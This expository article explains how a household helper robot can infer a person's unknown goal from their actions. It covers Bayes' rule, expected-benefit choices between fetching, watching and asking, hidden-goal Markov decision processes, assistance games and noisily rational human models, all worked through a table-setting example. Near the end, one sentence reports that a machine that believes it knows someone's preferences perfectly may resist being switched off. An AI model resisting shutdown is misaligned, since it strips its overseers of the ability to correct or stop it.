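# Helping with household tasks when the person's goal and preferences are unknown

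## How to help with a plan you cannot see

A household helper is a robot, or a software agent in a simulated home, that assists a person with chores such as setting a table, loading a dishwasher or preparing a meal. It can wait for orders, but giving orders is work for the person. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) cites user studies in which people would rather have a robot learn their habits by watching than instruct it all the time. It also cites research on domestic work that describes the ideal helper as someone who sees what needs doing and does it unasked. Such a helper has to act before it knows for certain what the person wants.

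Setting a table is a simple example. The person may want one, two or three place settings, each with a plate, a fork and a glass. The glasses may be wine glasses or water glasses, and the settings may go on the kitchen table or the coffee table. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible goals. The helper sees only the first few actions, such as the person walking to a drawer and picking up two forks, and has to decide whether to fetch something, ask, or keep watching.

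The example comes from *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023), which made table-setting one of the tasks in Online Watch-And-Help, a benchmark set in simulated apartments that *MindZero* (2026) still uses. The benchmark is harder than the version with twelve possibilities, because the helper isn't told that the task is table-setting. The forks might be going into the dishwasher, and loading the dishwasher alone allows 315 goals, one for every mix of three to seven forks, plates and glasses.

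### What makes the guess hard

The helper sees only part of the plan, the person may change it, and people differ in taste. These difficulties need different remedies, so it helps to consider them separately.

When a person picks up two forks, a helper can guess that they are setting a table for two, but they may come back for a third, and the helper doesn't know which glasses or table they want. The helper can still be useful if it sticks to what the remaining possible goals have in common. In an illustration by Puig and colleagues, the person has picked up two forks and the helper is fairly sure of two settings but unsure of the location, so it hands the person two plates and lets them choose the table. The person can also help by acting legibly, which means choosing early actions that reveal the goal. *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (2026) treats this as the person's part in an arrangement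 where the assistant infers the goal from behaviour. For example, taking out the wine glasses before the forks immediately tells the helper what is hardest to guess.

However, the person may not yet have decided some of what the helper is trying to find out. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that intentions are plans, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) summarises his view that these plans are typically partial and that people fill them in as circumstances change. Someone who has decided to lay the table for two may not have thought about glasses. Watching more closely will not reveal a choice the person has not made, and asking "wine or water?" may prompt them to make it.

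People also change their minds. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who walks down a street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be taking an erratic route to the same place, she may have changed her destination, or she may have finished an errand that the onlooker missed, such as posting a letter. Similarly, a person who takes two wine glasses out of the cupboard and then puts them back may or may not have changed their mind. According to *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), most earlier work on robots that infer goals assumes that the person's intent stays the same throughout the task. The paper adds that a change is hard to spot when different goals share actions, as when chopped vegetables could go into a salad or a stew. A change is especially hard to spot when someone is setting a table,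 because the plates and forks are the same whichever glasses go with them. A person who switches from wine to water while laying the forks does nothing visibly different until they reach for a glass.

Help already given can still be useful after the person's goal changes. Ghose and colleagues imagine a robot helping a mason whose crew moves indoors when it starts to rain. The water the robot has brought can still be used to rinse tools, but mixing more mortar would now be counterproductive. Likewise, the plates already on the table can still be used.

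Differences in taste are harder to see in a single evening. *Control Without Control* (2026) studies assistive robots that respond to people's natural behaviour rather than to commands. One participant preferred the adaptive robot because "it was much faster" and another because "it moved slower, like I wanted", so no single speed would have suited both. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), which deals with assistants on personal devices, notes that preferences are hidden, differ between users, depend on context, and may shift as the person gets used to the assistant.

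### Goal, plan and preference

The goal is the state of the home that the person wants from the present task, such as three plates, three forks and three wine glasses on the kitchen table. The plan is the sequence of actions the person intends to take to reach that goal, such as bringing plates before glasses, in two trips. A preference is a lasting taste about what is done or how, such as liking to use wine glasses when friends come round or liking to lay out the glasses oneself. Baker and colleagues similarly describe general preferences as applying across situations, while goals arise anew in each one.

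A helper can be right about one part of what a person wants and wrong about another. It may know that the person likes wine glasses but not that tonight's guests are driving and won't need them. It may know tonight's goal but disrupt the plan by standing at the cupboard when the person wants to get past. Or it may bring the correct glasses to the table on time, when the person enjoys doing that part alone.

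Patel and Chernova make a similar distinction mathematically. In their model, the person pursues a goal using a policy, a rule for choosing the next action given the goal and the state of the home. The goal depends on a hidden state that includes hunger, fatigue, other people and outside events. A robot that knows both the goal and the policy only has to react. If it knows the goal but not the policy, it has to learn how this person does the job. If it knows neither, it has to offer what they call unprompted assistance, and the helper at the table is in that position. They also point out that a method that infers the goal from the present task and treats all users alike cannot anticipate that this person takes coffee with cream and sugar until the person adds them, when it is too late to help.

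Knowing more about a person's preferences would narrow the helper's guess, but perhaps not to a single answer. *Vision* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in proactive assistants, separates what the assistant has yet to learn from variability in the person's own behaviour. If someone uses wine glasses on about half of all evenings and follows no pattern, a helper that observes them for a year will learn how often they use the glasses but still be unable to predict whether they will tonight. The helper should then stop expecting more data to resolve the ambiguity.

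### Belief and Bayes' rule

The helper's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible goals. Philosophers call these probabilities credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core rules for them. First, credences must be non-negative and sum to 1. Second, when evidence arrives, the credence in each possibility that conflicts with it drops to zero, and the rest are multiplied by a common factor so that the total is 1 again.

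Suppose that wine glasses and water glasses start at even odds. The person opens the cupboard that holds the wine glasses. Someone who wants wine glasses does this with probability 0.8, and someone who wants water glasses with probability 0.2. Now picture 100 such evenings. On 50 of them the person wants wine glasses and opens this cupboard 40 times. On the other 50 the person wants water glasses and opens it 10 times. The open door rules out the 50 evenings on which it stays shut. Of the 50 that remain, 40 are wine evenings, so the belief in wine glasses rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Bayes' rule does the same sum in one line:

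$$P(\text{wine}\mid\text{cupboard})=\frac{0.8\times 0.5}{0.8\times 0.5+0.2\times 0.5}=0.8$$

Each of the twelve goals starts with a probability of 1/12, or about 0.083. If the cupboard is equally informative whatever the number of settings or the choice of table, the six wine goals rise to about 0.133 each and the six water goals fall to about 0.033 each. The helper now has a much better idea of which glasses the person wants, but still has no evidence about where to put them.

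Baker and colleagues get figures like 0.8 and 0.2 from a model of planning. They assume that people usually, but not always, choose actions that reach their goals with little effort. They then use inverse planning, which means working out which goal would make the observed actions a sensible plan. The model has to allow for mistakes, because if it gave opening the wrong cupboard a probability of zero, one absent-minded mistake would rule out water glasses no matter what evidence came later.

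The starting odds matter as much as the evidence. In a household that uses wine glasses on one evening in ten, the same open cupboard raises the belief in wine only to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31, so water glasses remain the better guess. The helper sets the starting odds from what it knows of the person's lasting tastes, before anybody moves. Without such knowledge, it may spread its belief evenly across the options, following the principle of indifference, which philosophers have long disputed.

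The person may also change their mind. The 0.8 is the probability that they wanted a wine glass when they opened the cupboard. If there is a one in ten chance that they have since switched to the other kind of glass, the probability that they want a wine glass now is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, although the helper has seen nothing new.

A more serious weakness is that Bayes' rule only moves probability among the goals on the list. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) warn in *AvE* that goal inference can fail when the true goal is missing from the list, or when people do not act in the roughly rational way the model assumes. If a person wants mugs and mugs are not among the helper's twelve goals, the helper will still become confident that the person wants something else, such as wine or water.

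Even with a sound belief of 0.8, the helper has to work out the expected benefit of fetching the glasses, which depends on how much the right glasses would help and how much trouble the wrong ones would cause. The decision also depends on what counts as help.

### Five standards of good help

Researchers have used at least five standards, and the evidence bears on them differently.

- The task is finished sooner: Puig and colleagues measure speedup as the number of steps the person needs alone, divided by the number needed with the helper, minus 1, so a table that takes 60 steps alone and 40 with help scores 0.5.
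- The person's true preference is satisfied: this is the aim in an assistance game, which Du and colleagues describe as a person and an agent working to maximise a common reward whose details only the person knows.
- The helper makes a sincere attempt to do what the person wants: Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, uses this test to define an "aligned" AI system, whether or not the attempt succeeds.
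- The person's options stay open: Du and colleagues propose that an agent should raise the person's empowerment, a measure of how many different future states the person can bring about.
- The person feels helped and in control: Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, study this through people's sense of control over their own actions and what results from them.

These measures often agree. A helper that promptly brings the right glasses to someone who is glad to have them does well on most measures. But suppose the helper, with its belief at 0.8, sets out three wine glasses within seconds, and the person wanted water glasses.

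What happens next depends on the person. When a robot misplaces something in the simulation that Patel and Chernova built, the simulated person can accept the result, undo it, or move the object to where it belongs. If our person undoes it, the robot's early start has wasted time, since there are now wine glasses to put away as well as water glasses to fetch. This extra work can far outweigh the help. With one earlier method, the simulated people did a net total of about 160 extra actions for every 100 they would have done alone. But the person may also accept the mistake and drink water out of a wine glass. Then the table is ready sooner, but the person has not got what they wanted. This would count as good help if we measured only how soon dinner starts, but it falls short by the standard of an assistance game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean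 Utilities* (2025) describes the robot's aim in such a game as maximising the human's own utility.

By Christiano's test, the same helper has done nothing wrong. His example is an assistant that buys apples because it believes someone likes them, when that person really prefers oranges. The assistant is still trying to do what the person wants. Christiano says that knowing more would make it a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. The test is stricter than it sounds, because a helper sincerely trying to do what the person wants should also consider whether to ask, weighing how much the choice matters to the person, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be. Christiano concedes that the definition is imprecise, and that "what H wants" (H being the human) is even harder to define than "trying".

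A helper that tries to keep the person's options open might bring both kinds of glass to the counter and let them choose. This protects against a wrong guess but leaves three glasses to put away. Du and colleagues give a starker example, in which a person is trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could clear a path or carry the person. Either might get them to the far end, but clearing a path lets the person remain the main actor. Keeping options open can also work against the person's goal when that goal requires giving some options up. For example, a table laid for dinner is no longer free for a jigsaw puzzle. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes a family that decides to have a child and thereby gives up many possible holidays, which is no reason for an assistant to stand in the way.

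A robot can bring the right glasses and still leave the person feeling less in control. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment on robot grasping in which giving the robot more autonomy improved performance but lowered the user's sense of agency. In *SHRIMP* (2026), where setting the table was one of three tasks, participants felt more in control when they could edit the robot's plan than when they saw no plan. Editing also meant a higher task load than only viewing the plan, although the difference was significant only for the easiest task, cleaning the table. In *Control Without Control*, some participants had a strong sense of control when the robot's movements fitted their own, while others felt it only when they could send deliberate signals.

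All five standards are harder to apply when one diner wants wine glasses and the other wants water glasses. *Vision* suggests that an assistant should represent each person's preferences separately from the procedure for reconciling them. The assistant could then ask the person whose preference is missing, point out the disagreement, propose a compromise that is easy to reverse, or follow a rule the household has already agreed on.

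## Theory of help as expected benefit

The usual theoretical approach to deciding how to help, such as whether to fetch the wine glasses, is to choose the action with the highest expected benefit to the person. The helper works out how much each action it could take would benefit the person under each possible goal, then weights those benefits by how likely it believes each goal to be. This takes one line of arithmetic for a single glass, but for a whole evening the calculation can be too hard for any known method to do exactly.

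### Fetching one glass, both glasses or a plate

Take one place setting, and suppose that the right glass saves the person 6 steps while the wrong one costs them 4, because they have to put it away again. If the helper's belief in wine is $p$, fetching a wine glass is worth

$$6p-4(1-p)=10p-4$$

steps. At even odds that comes to 1 step, and at 0.8 it comes to 4. Below 0.4 the helper does better to leave the wine glass in the cupboard. The break-even point depends on how the harm compares with the saving. If the wrong glass cost 14 steps, say because it then needed washing by hand, the helper would need a belief of at least 14/(6 + 14), or 0.7.

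The helper could also bring one of each. One glass is right and the other is wrong, so the pair is worth 6 − 4 = 2 steps whatever the helper believes. Bringing both is better than bringing only the likelier glass when the helper assigns that glass a probability below 0.6.

A plate is a safer choice because all twelve goals include one. If fetching it saves 5 steps, the expected benefit is 5 steps whatever the helper believes about the person's goal. A helper at even odds that has to choose between these errands should bring the plate.

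### Watching and asking

The helper may do better to learn more before fetching the glasses. Suppose the person is about to open one of the two cupboards. As before, whichever door opens, the helper goes from even odds to a belief of 0.8 in one kind of glass. Fetching that kind is then worth 4, so watching first is worth 4 minus the steps lost because the glass arrives later.

Asking does better if the person knows the answer and gives it truthfully. The helper then always brings the right glass, so asking is worth 6 steps minus the burden of the question, also measured in steps.

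| Choice | Worth at even odds | Worth at a belief of 0.8 in wine |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a wine glass | 1 | 4 |
| Fetch one of each | 2 | 2 |
| Watch one action, then decide | 4 − delay | 4.32 − delay |
| Ask, then fetch | 6 − cost of question | 6 − cost of question |
| Fetch a plate | 5 | 5 |

Leaving the plate aside, the best choice at even odds depends on the two costs:

- Asking wins if the question costs less than 4 steps and also less than the delay plus 2.
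- Watching wins if the delay is under 2 steps and the question costs more than the delay plus 2.
- Bringing one of each wins if the delay is over 2 steps and the question costs more than 4.

For example, if the person is deep in conversation with a guest, asking might carry a penalty of 5 steps and waiting a moment a penalty of 1, so the helper should wait and watch. If the guests are already sitting down and the penalty for waiting is 3, it should bring both kinds of glass. At even odds, bringing only one glass is never the best choice, because bringing both always has a higher expected benefit.

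At a belief of 0.8, there is less to learn from watching. If the helper watches one more action of the same kind, the person opens the wine cupboard on 68 evenings in 100, and the belief rises to 0.94. On the other 32 it falls to 0.5, and the helper brings both glasses. The average benefit is 4.32 steps, only about a third of a step more than fetching the wine glass at once. Above a belief of 6/7, or about 0.86, no single action of this kind could change what the helper brings, so watching one has no value. Asking still helps there, but not much. Before subtracting the burden of asking, a question gains 10(1 − *p*) steps over fetching the likelier glass, where 10 is the difference in steps between the right glass and the wrong one. That is 2 steps at 0.8 and half a step at 0.95. This calculation puts numbers on what Christiano wanted a sincere helper to weigh before asking.

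A helper can usually watch the person while it works. If it fetches the plate first, it saves 5 steps and may see the person open a cupboard on the way. If it does, the glass is then worth 4, for a total of 9. Bringing both glasses first and then the plate gives 2 + 5 = 7.

The helper can also act so that the person reveals their goal sooner. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) proposes that a robot steer the person towards "critical decision points", where people with different goals would act differently. The robot simulates several possible futures and picks an action that yields a lot of information without slowing the task too much. At the table, laying out the plates and forks leaves the person with nothing to do next except choose glasses. This is harmless because the person wanted the plates anyway. Steering them to the cupboard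 before they were ready would inconvenience them, and the helper would have to count that against the expected benefit.

### The hidden-goal model

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, set out a general version of this calculation, which they call a hidden-goal Markov decision process. It describes an episode, such as one evening's table-setting, in which the person and the helper take turns. The model has these parts:

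- the states the home can be in, and a finite list of goals
- the person's possible actions and the helper's, which usually include doing nothing
- the probability that each action turns one state into another
- the reward for each action, judged from the person's point of view
- the person's policy, which gives the probability of each of their actions in each state under each goal
- the starting odds over states and over goals.

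The helper sees the state of the home and the person's actions, but not their goal. It tries to maximise the expected total reward for the episode. The person need not act well, but the helper has to know or learn how they act.

This is a special case of a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step choice in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and the action taken. In a POMDP, the decision-maker cannot see the whole state. It receives clues and has to act on its belief about the rest. Here the hidden part is just the goal, which stays fixed until the episode ends. In effect there are twelve copies of the same kitchen, one for each goal, and the helper starts the evening in one of them without knowing which. (A person who switches from wine to water halfway through falls outside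 the model.)

Fern and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the problem is not much easier than a general POMDP, even though so little is hidden. They showed that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether any policy for the helper reaches a given expected reward within a limited number of steps. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and no known method solves them all in polynomial time. The result holds even with deterministic dynamics, where every action has a single predictable effect on the home.

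The proof turns a known hard puzzle into a helping problem. In the puzzle, two sides take turns setting the variables in a logical formula made of several clauses, and the question is whether one side can make every clause true however the other side plays. In the helping version, the person secretly picks one clause as their goal and sets their share of the variables by tossing a coin. The helper sets the rest and earns a reward of 1 if the secret clause comes out true. Its expected reward can reach 1 only if it can make every clause true however the coin tosses turn out. Anyone who could tell whether the helper can reach an expected reward of 1 could therefore solve the puzzle. All the chance is in the person's behaviour, and the home itself is perfectly predictable.

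Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological". In them, the person's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help, whereas opening the wine cupboard reveals a good deal. So the theorem is a reason not to expect one efficient method that is exactly right in every case, but it doesn't show that helping to set a table is hard.

For practical use, they take a shortcut. The helper estimates how good an action would be under each possible goal, assuming it will know the goal from the next step onwards. It then averages these values, weighted by how likely it thinks each goal is. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses the same shortcut for an assistant that infers goals from both actions and instructions.

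The shortcut exaggerates the value of waiting. At even odds it rates a moment's wait at 6 minus the delay instead of 4 minus the delay, because it assumes that the helper will know the right glass by then. If the person spends that moment laying forks, the helper learns nothing about glasses, and the shortcut recommends waiting again. It also assigns no value to asking, since it assumes that the helper will learn the answer anyway. Fern and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores the value of gathering information and tends to favour doing nothing when the goal is unclear, but they argue that a person's first few actions often reveal the goal. Planning further ahead helps somewhat. In their simulations of a game in which the helper opens doors, looking three steps ahead raised the saving in the person's actions from 54% to 62%, but increased the time needed to choose each action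 from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds.

### A helper that makes few mistakes

Three possibilities make helping difficult in the general model. The person may act so badly when left alone that the helper can learn little about the goal from their actions. They may ignore help that would have been useful. And the helper may leave them worse off than they would have been without it. Fern and colleagues therefore defined a narrower helper-action model, in which the person is competent without help, always accepts help that suits the goal, and loses nothing when the help is unsuitable.

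In this model, each of the person's actions has a matching helper action that makes it easier. For example, if the helper opens a door the person was heading for, the person walks through and the helper scores 1. If the person was heading elsewhere, they open another door and are no worse off. An oracle, a helper that knew the goal, would score 1 on every turn. The real helper's regret is the difference between the oracle's total score and its own, which here equals the number of helper actions the person doesn't use.

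Finding the very best policy is still PSPACE-complete, although here the proof needs some randomness in the environment. But a simple rule comes close. The helper keeps a list of the goals that are still possible and offers whatever action suits the largest share of the probability on that list. The rule is short-sighted, since it considers only the next offer. Even so, the expected number of refusals is at most the entropy of the starting odds:

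$$H=-\sum_g P(g)\log_2 P(g)$$

Entropy measures how uncertain the helper is at the start. With twelve equally likely goals, entropy is log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. If one goal has a probability of one half and the other eleven share the rest equally, entropy falls to about 2.7 bits.

The logarithm is to base 2 because each refusal removes at least half of the remaining probability. If the offer suited goals holding half or more of that probability, a refusal rules those goals out. If it suited less than half, so did every alternative, including the action the person took instead, and only goals that fit that action remain. At the table, the helper might offer a wine glass and be refused, which leaves six goals. It then offers to put things on the kitchen table and is refused again, which leaves three goals that differ only in the number of settings. If the person also refuses a second setting,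 they must want one setting, with a water glass, on the coffee table. With twelve equally likely goals, the logarithm is about 3.6, so there can be at most three refusals in an evening.

No rule could do much better than the simple one in every case. Fern and colleagues constructed an example in which the expected number of refusals is at least ½ log₂ N for any helper, where N is the number of goals. With 16 goals, that is at least 2 refusals, while the simple rule guarantees no more than 4.

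The guarantee holds only if its conditions are met, and the wrong glass violates one of them by making the person take 4 extra steps. If that were the only harm, the guaranteed count of refusals would still hold, but each refusal would leave the helper 10 steps behind the oracle, and three refusals would lose more steps than a few good guesses could recover. The rule also permanently eliminates any goal the person refuses, so if they absent-mindedly wave away the wine glass they wanted, the helper will never offer it again.

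The scoring is also narrow, because the helper scores by predicting the person's next action. *AssistanceZero* (2025), a paper on training AI assistants, argues that an assistant's actions should complement the user's, "rather than merely predicting or replacing them". If the person is already reaching for the forks, for example, a good helper would get something else.

### When the person acts strategically

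The hidden-goal model treats the person as part of the environment. The person acts in a certain way under each goal, and the helper chooses the best response. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the person a player as well. In its model, called the assistance game, the person and the robot share a payoff that depends on a parameter θ, which only the person can see. Both know the initial probabilities of θ's possible values and see the state of the world and each other's actions. For the table, θ could be one of the twelve goals. Because the payoff is shared, both benefit when the person teaches and the robot learns, so neither behavior has to be written into the rules.

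Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first, and this person's θ is 0.51, so they very slightly prefer paperclips. Someone working alone would make two paperclips. A robot that assumes people act as if they were alone concludes that θ is between 0.5 and 1, and makes 90 paperclips. These are worth 45.9 to the person, or 46.9 in total with the first two.

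If the person instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02 on their own two items, but the robot infers that they have no strong preference and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The best way to do the job alone can therefore be a poor way to show somebody what you want. With these numbers, making one of each is better whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

The same can be true when setting the table. Suppose that getting a wine glass out before the forks takes the person one extra step but lets the helper know for certain which glasses to bring. The helper's contribution rises from 2, for bringing one of each, to 6. The person is 3 steps better off overall, provided the helper understands the signal.

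The best pair of policies in an assistance game assumes that the two players coordinate perfectly before the person learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a real robot would also have to deal with coordination problems and uncertainty about the other player's strategy. For example, a person who has just brought a helper home has not agreed on a strategy with it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people are as strategically optimal as the theory supposes, so they fix a model of how the person behaves. This turns the game back into a POMDP for the helper.

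The theory also assumes that the person knows θ from the start and that θ doesn't change, so it doesn't cover a person who hasn't yet thought about glasses. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) notes that earlier analyses assumed that both players see the whole state of the world. That assumption fails when the helper is in the kitchen and the person is in the dining room, because each can see things the other can't.

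Assistance games are easier to solve than general cooperative games with hidden information, because only the person's knowledge of θ is private. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that any such game can be rewritten as a POMDP for a single imaginary coordinator. The robot can then act optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ. But the coordinator must choose a rule for what the person would do under every possible θ. With twelve goals and five actions, there are 5¹², or about 244 million, such rules to consider at each step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the person has full information. Planning over all the beliefs the robot might come to hold is still too slow to do while the robot is working.

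A person and a helper who live together can also learn from one evening to the next. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first provably efficient learning methods for assistance games that the same pair play repeatedly. The benchmark is 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the total payoff that the best joint policies chosen in hindsight would earn over *T* rounds. The pair's total shortfall from this benchmark grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round halves each time the number of rounds grows sixteenfold. If both players can use a shared string of random numbers, the total shortfall grows only as about $T^{1/2}$, and the average halves with each fourfold increase in rounds. However, the guarantee requires the person to follow a learning algorithm too, which people at home are unlikely to do.

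### Learning while helping

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah and colleagues, 2020) argues against splitting the job between one module that learns what the person wants and another that then carries it out. Rohin Shah explained the argument on the podcast TalkRL with the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. She is at the office and can't be reached, and the robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three. If the robot plans its learning and its actions together, it can make the crust now, ask Alice about the filling when she gets home, and then finish the pie. A robot that has to finish learning before it starts cooking must either guess the filling or waste the time until she gets home.

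Like the plate, the crust has the same value whatever the answer is, and making it fills the time until the answer arrives.

Planning the two together also improves the questions. Shah imagines a household robot whose only task at first is to learn its owner's preferences. It asks when they like to have dinner, then what colour they would paint the house, and then where they would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. Each answer would tell it something about the owner's preferences. But a robot that considers what it is likely to do can predict that it will probably never need the third answer, so it can put off that question unless the aliens arrive. Similarly, a helper has no reason to ask which glasses a person prefers when they are eating alone and drinking from the bottle.

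The third benefit is that the robot can learn from what people do and help them in the same episode. In Shah's example, the robot starts by loading dirty dishes into the dishwasher. It then notices the person collecting ingredients for a pie, and gets out the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A system that separates learning from acting could watch one whole baking session and help with the next, but it would give no help during the first.

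Shah acknowledges that the argument describes what a mathematically optimal helper would do and leaves aside how to build one. An exact solution is intractable because the helper would have to update its belief over every preference the person might have. Learning first and then acting is also equivalent to combining the two in the special case where all communication happens before any work begins. Combining them helps when information arrives after the work has started, as it usually does when a person would rather get on with the job than explain it.

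### When the helper has the wrong belief or the wrong payoff

The action with the highest expected benefit is a good choice only if the probabilities and benefits are right. In the helper-action model, a wrong prior does limited harm. Fern and colleagues showed that it raises the bound on expected refusals by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the helper's starting probabilities are from the true ones. A helper that starts by treating the twelve goals as equally likely will face no more than three refusals, even if the household has strong habits.

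In the glasses example, where a mistake adds steps, a helper with a wrong prior can be worse than no helper. Suppose a household uses wine glasses half the time, but the helper starts with a belief of 0.95 that the person wants one. It expects to save 5.5 steps by fetching a wine glass, when the true figure is 1. It expects no benefit from watching first, and would ask a question only if asking took less effort than half a step. If the person then opens the water-glass cupboard before the helper has moved, the helper's belief falls only to 0.83, so it still fetches the wine glass. The true probability of wine is now 0.2, so doing so adds 2 steps on average. This helper needs to ask more than one with an accurate prior does, but it is less inclined to, because it uses the same faulty belief to judge whether asking is worthwhile.

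*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which the person can't correct the robot. The person and the robot are building one of two possible shapes out of blocks. The shape the person wants requires their next block to go at the side, while the other shape allows it to go at the side or on top. If the person places the block at the side, the robot reasons that someone who wanted the first shape would always do this, and that someone who wanted the second would do it half the time. If the robot's belief in the right shape was 0.3, that belief rises only to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or about 0.46. The robot still considers the other shape more likely and completes it with its next block. If the person puts their block on top instead, the robot also completes the wrong shape. Whenever the robot starts with more than two thirds of its belief on the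 wrong goal, nothing the person does can prevent this. The result depends on the robot reading the person literally, as someone who is simply getting on with the job.

Complete certainty is worse still, because Bayes' rule cannot lower a probability of 1. In *2020 Progress Report*, a review of work at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, Russell (2020) writes that a machine that is unsure what people want will let someone switch it off, because it assumes the person knows best. But it can resist if a bad prior leads it to believe that it already knows their preferences perfectly.

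When the true goal is missing from the helper's list, the helper gives it zero probability and the Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes infinite, so the guarantee on refusals no longer holds. Suppose the real chances are 0.3 for wine glasses, 0.3 for water glasses and 0.4 for mugs, but the helper's list omits mugs and it believes the two kinds of glass are equally likely. It expects to gain 2 steps by bringing one of each. But when the person wants a mug, both glasses are wrong and the pair loses 8 steps, which makes the average result a loss of 2. Bringing only one glass would lose 1 on average, and bringing neither would be best. Hedging protects against uncertainty among the listed goals, but it makes matters worse when the true goal is not listed.

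Fern and colleagues say that doing without a known list of goals is "more problematic" than learning the person's habits, because the helper can never observe goals directly. They suggest that a designer can often write a list that is incomplete but still useful. It also helps to leave some probability for "something else". If the wine glass and the water glass each have a probability of 0.4 and something else has 0.2, then one glass and the pair are both worth zero. A one-in-five chance of an unlisted goal therefore removes any reason to guess between the two glasses when they are equally likely. The plate is still worth 5 if the unlisted goal includes one. An open question such as "what would you like to drink from?" could also reveal that the person wants the mug, whereas "wine or water?" might not.

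Leaving out a cost causes a different kind of error, which can occur even when the helper knows exactly which glass the person wants. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, warn that systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error to maximise a reward, are indifferent to anything the designer forgot to include in that reward. A robot rewarded only for cleaning the house has no reason to avoid breaking things. Suppose the person setting the table likes laying out the glasses, and would accept 3 extra steps for each one they get to lay out themselves. Fetching a wine glass is then worth 10*p* − 7, so the helper should do it only if its belief *p* is above 0.7. Bringing one of each goes from a gain of 2 steps to a loss of 4. Even with a belief of 1, the benefit is 3 steps instead of 6, and it would be zero if the person cared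 twice as much about laying out the glasses.

Both the hidden-goal model and the assistance game can represent this person. In each, the reward can depend on who does each task as well as on the final state of the table, so a designer could include "prefers to do the glasses" among the possible values of θ and let the helper learn whether it applies. If the designer leaves it out, the helper can't learn it by watching longer, and it will record a success when the person politely accepts a glass and the table is ready sooner.

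## What a person's actions can reveal

Inverse planning requires a model of how people choose actions. Figures like the 0.8 and 0.2 for opening the wine cupboard come from this model. In the usual model, the person is noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls this the standard model of human decision-making.

### The noisily rational person

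In this model, the better an action serves the person's goal, the more likely they are to take it:

$$P(a\mid g)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(a,g)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(a',g)}}$$

Here $Q(a,g)$ is the value of action $a$ to someone with goal $g$, for example the negative of the number of steps the job will take if they start with $a$. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better action.

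Suppose opening the wrong cupboard first costs the person 2 steps. The odds that they open the right one first are then $e^{2\beta}$ to 1. If β is about 0.69, the odds are 4 to 1, which gives the familiar probability of 0.8. If β is 0, they are equally likely to open either cupboard. If β is 2, the probability that they open the right one first is 0.98, and it approaches 1 as β grows.

Baker and colleagues tested whether people read actions in roughly this way. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through a maze towards one of three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was. While the dot's path was the shortest route to two goals, they rated those two about equally likely. Once the dot rounded an obstacle and moved towards one of them, they rated that goal as clearly more likely. The model's predictions closely matched these ratings.

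Choosing β is harder with a real person, and it is safer to set it too low than too high. Suppose someone who wants a wine glass absent-mindedly opens the water cupboard. A helper that started at even odds lowers its belief in wine to 0.2 if β is 0.69, and to 0.02 if β is 2. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) proved in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that after a mistake like this, the likelihood of the true goal falls exponentially as β rises. A low β does less harm when the person makes no mistakes, because the evidence still favours the true goal at least as much as any other, and the helper only takes longer to become confident.

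Ghosal and colleagues suggest estimating β by watching the person do a few tasks whose goal the helper already knows. At home, that might mean asking them to set the table in a specified way. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias* instead varies β with how reliable each choice is likely to be. For example, a helper could lower β while the person is on the phone.

Some mistakes are systematic. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who can see only a few steps ahead, and so heads for a nearby reward and misses a larger one further off. A robot that assumes this person is noisily rational concludes that the nearby reward must be worth nearly as much as the larger one. Similarly, someone may grab the tumblers on the draining board because they forgot about the wine glasses at the back of the cupboard. In that study, using the wrong model of the person did far more damage than the irrationality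 itself. However, the study kept β at 10. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to data and found that this improved inference even when people's errors were systematic, so part of the damage may come from setting β too high, which assumes that people are more careful than they are.

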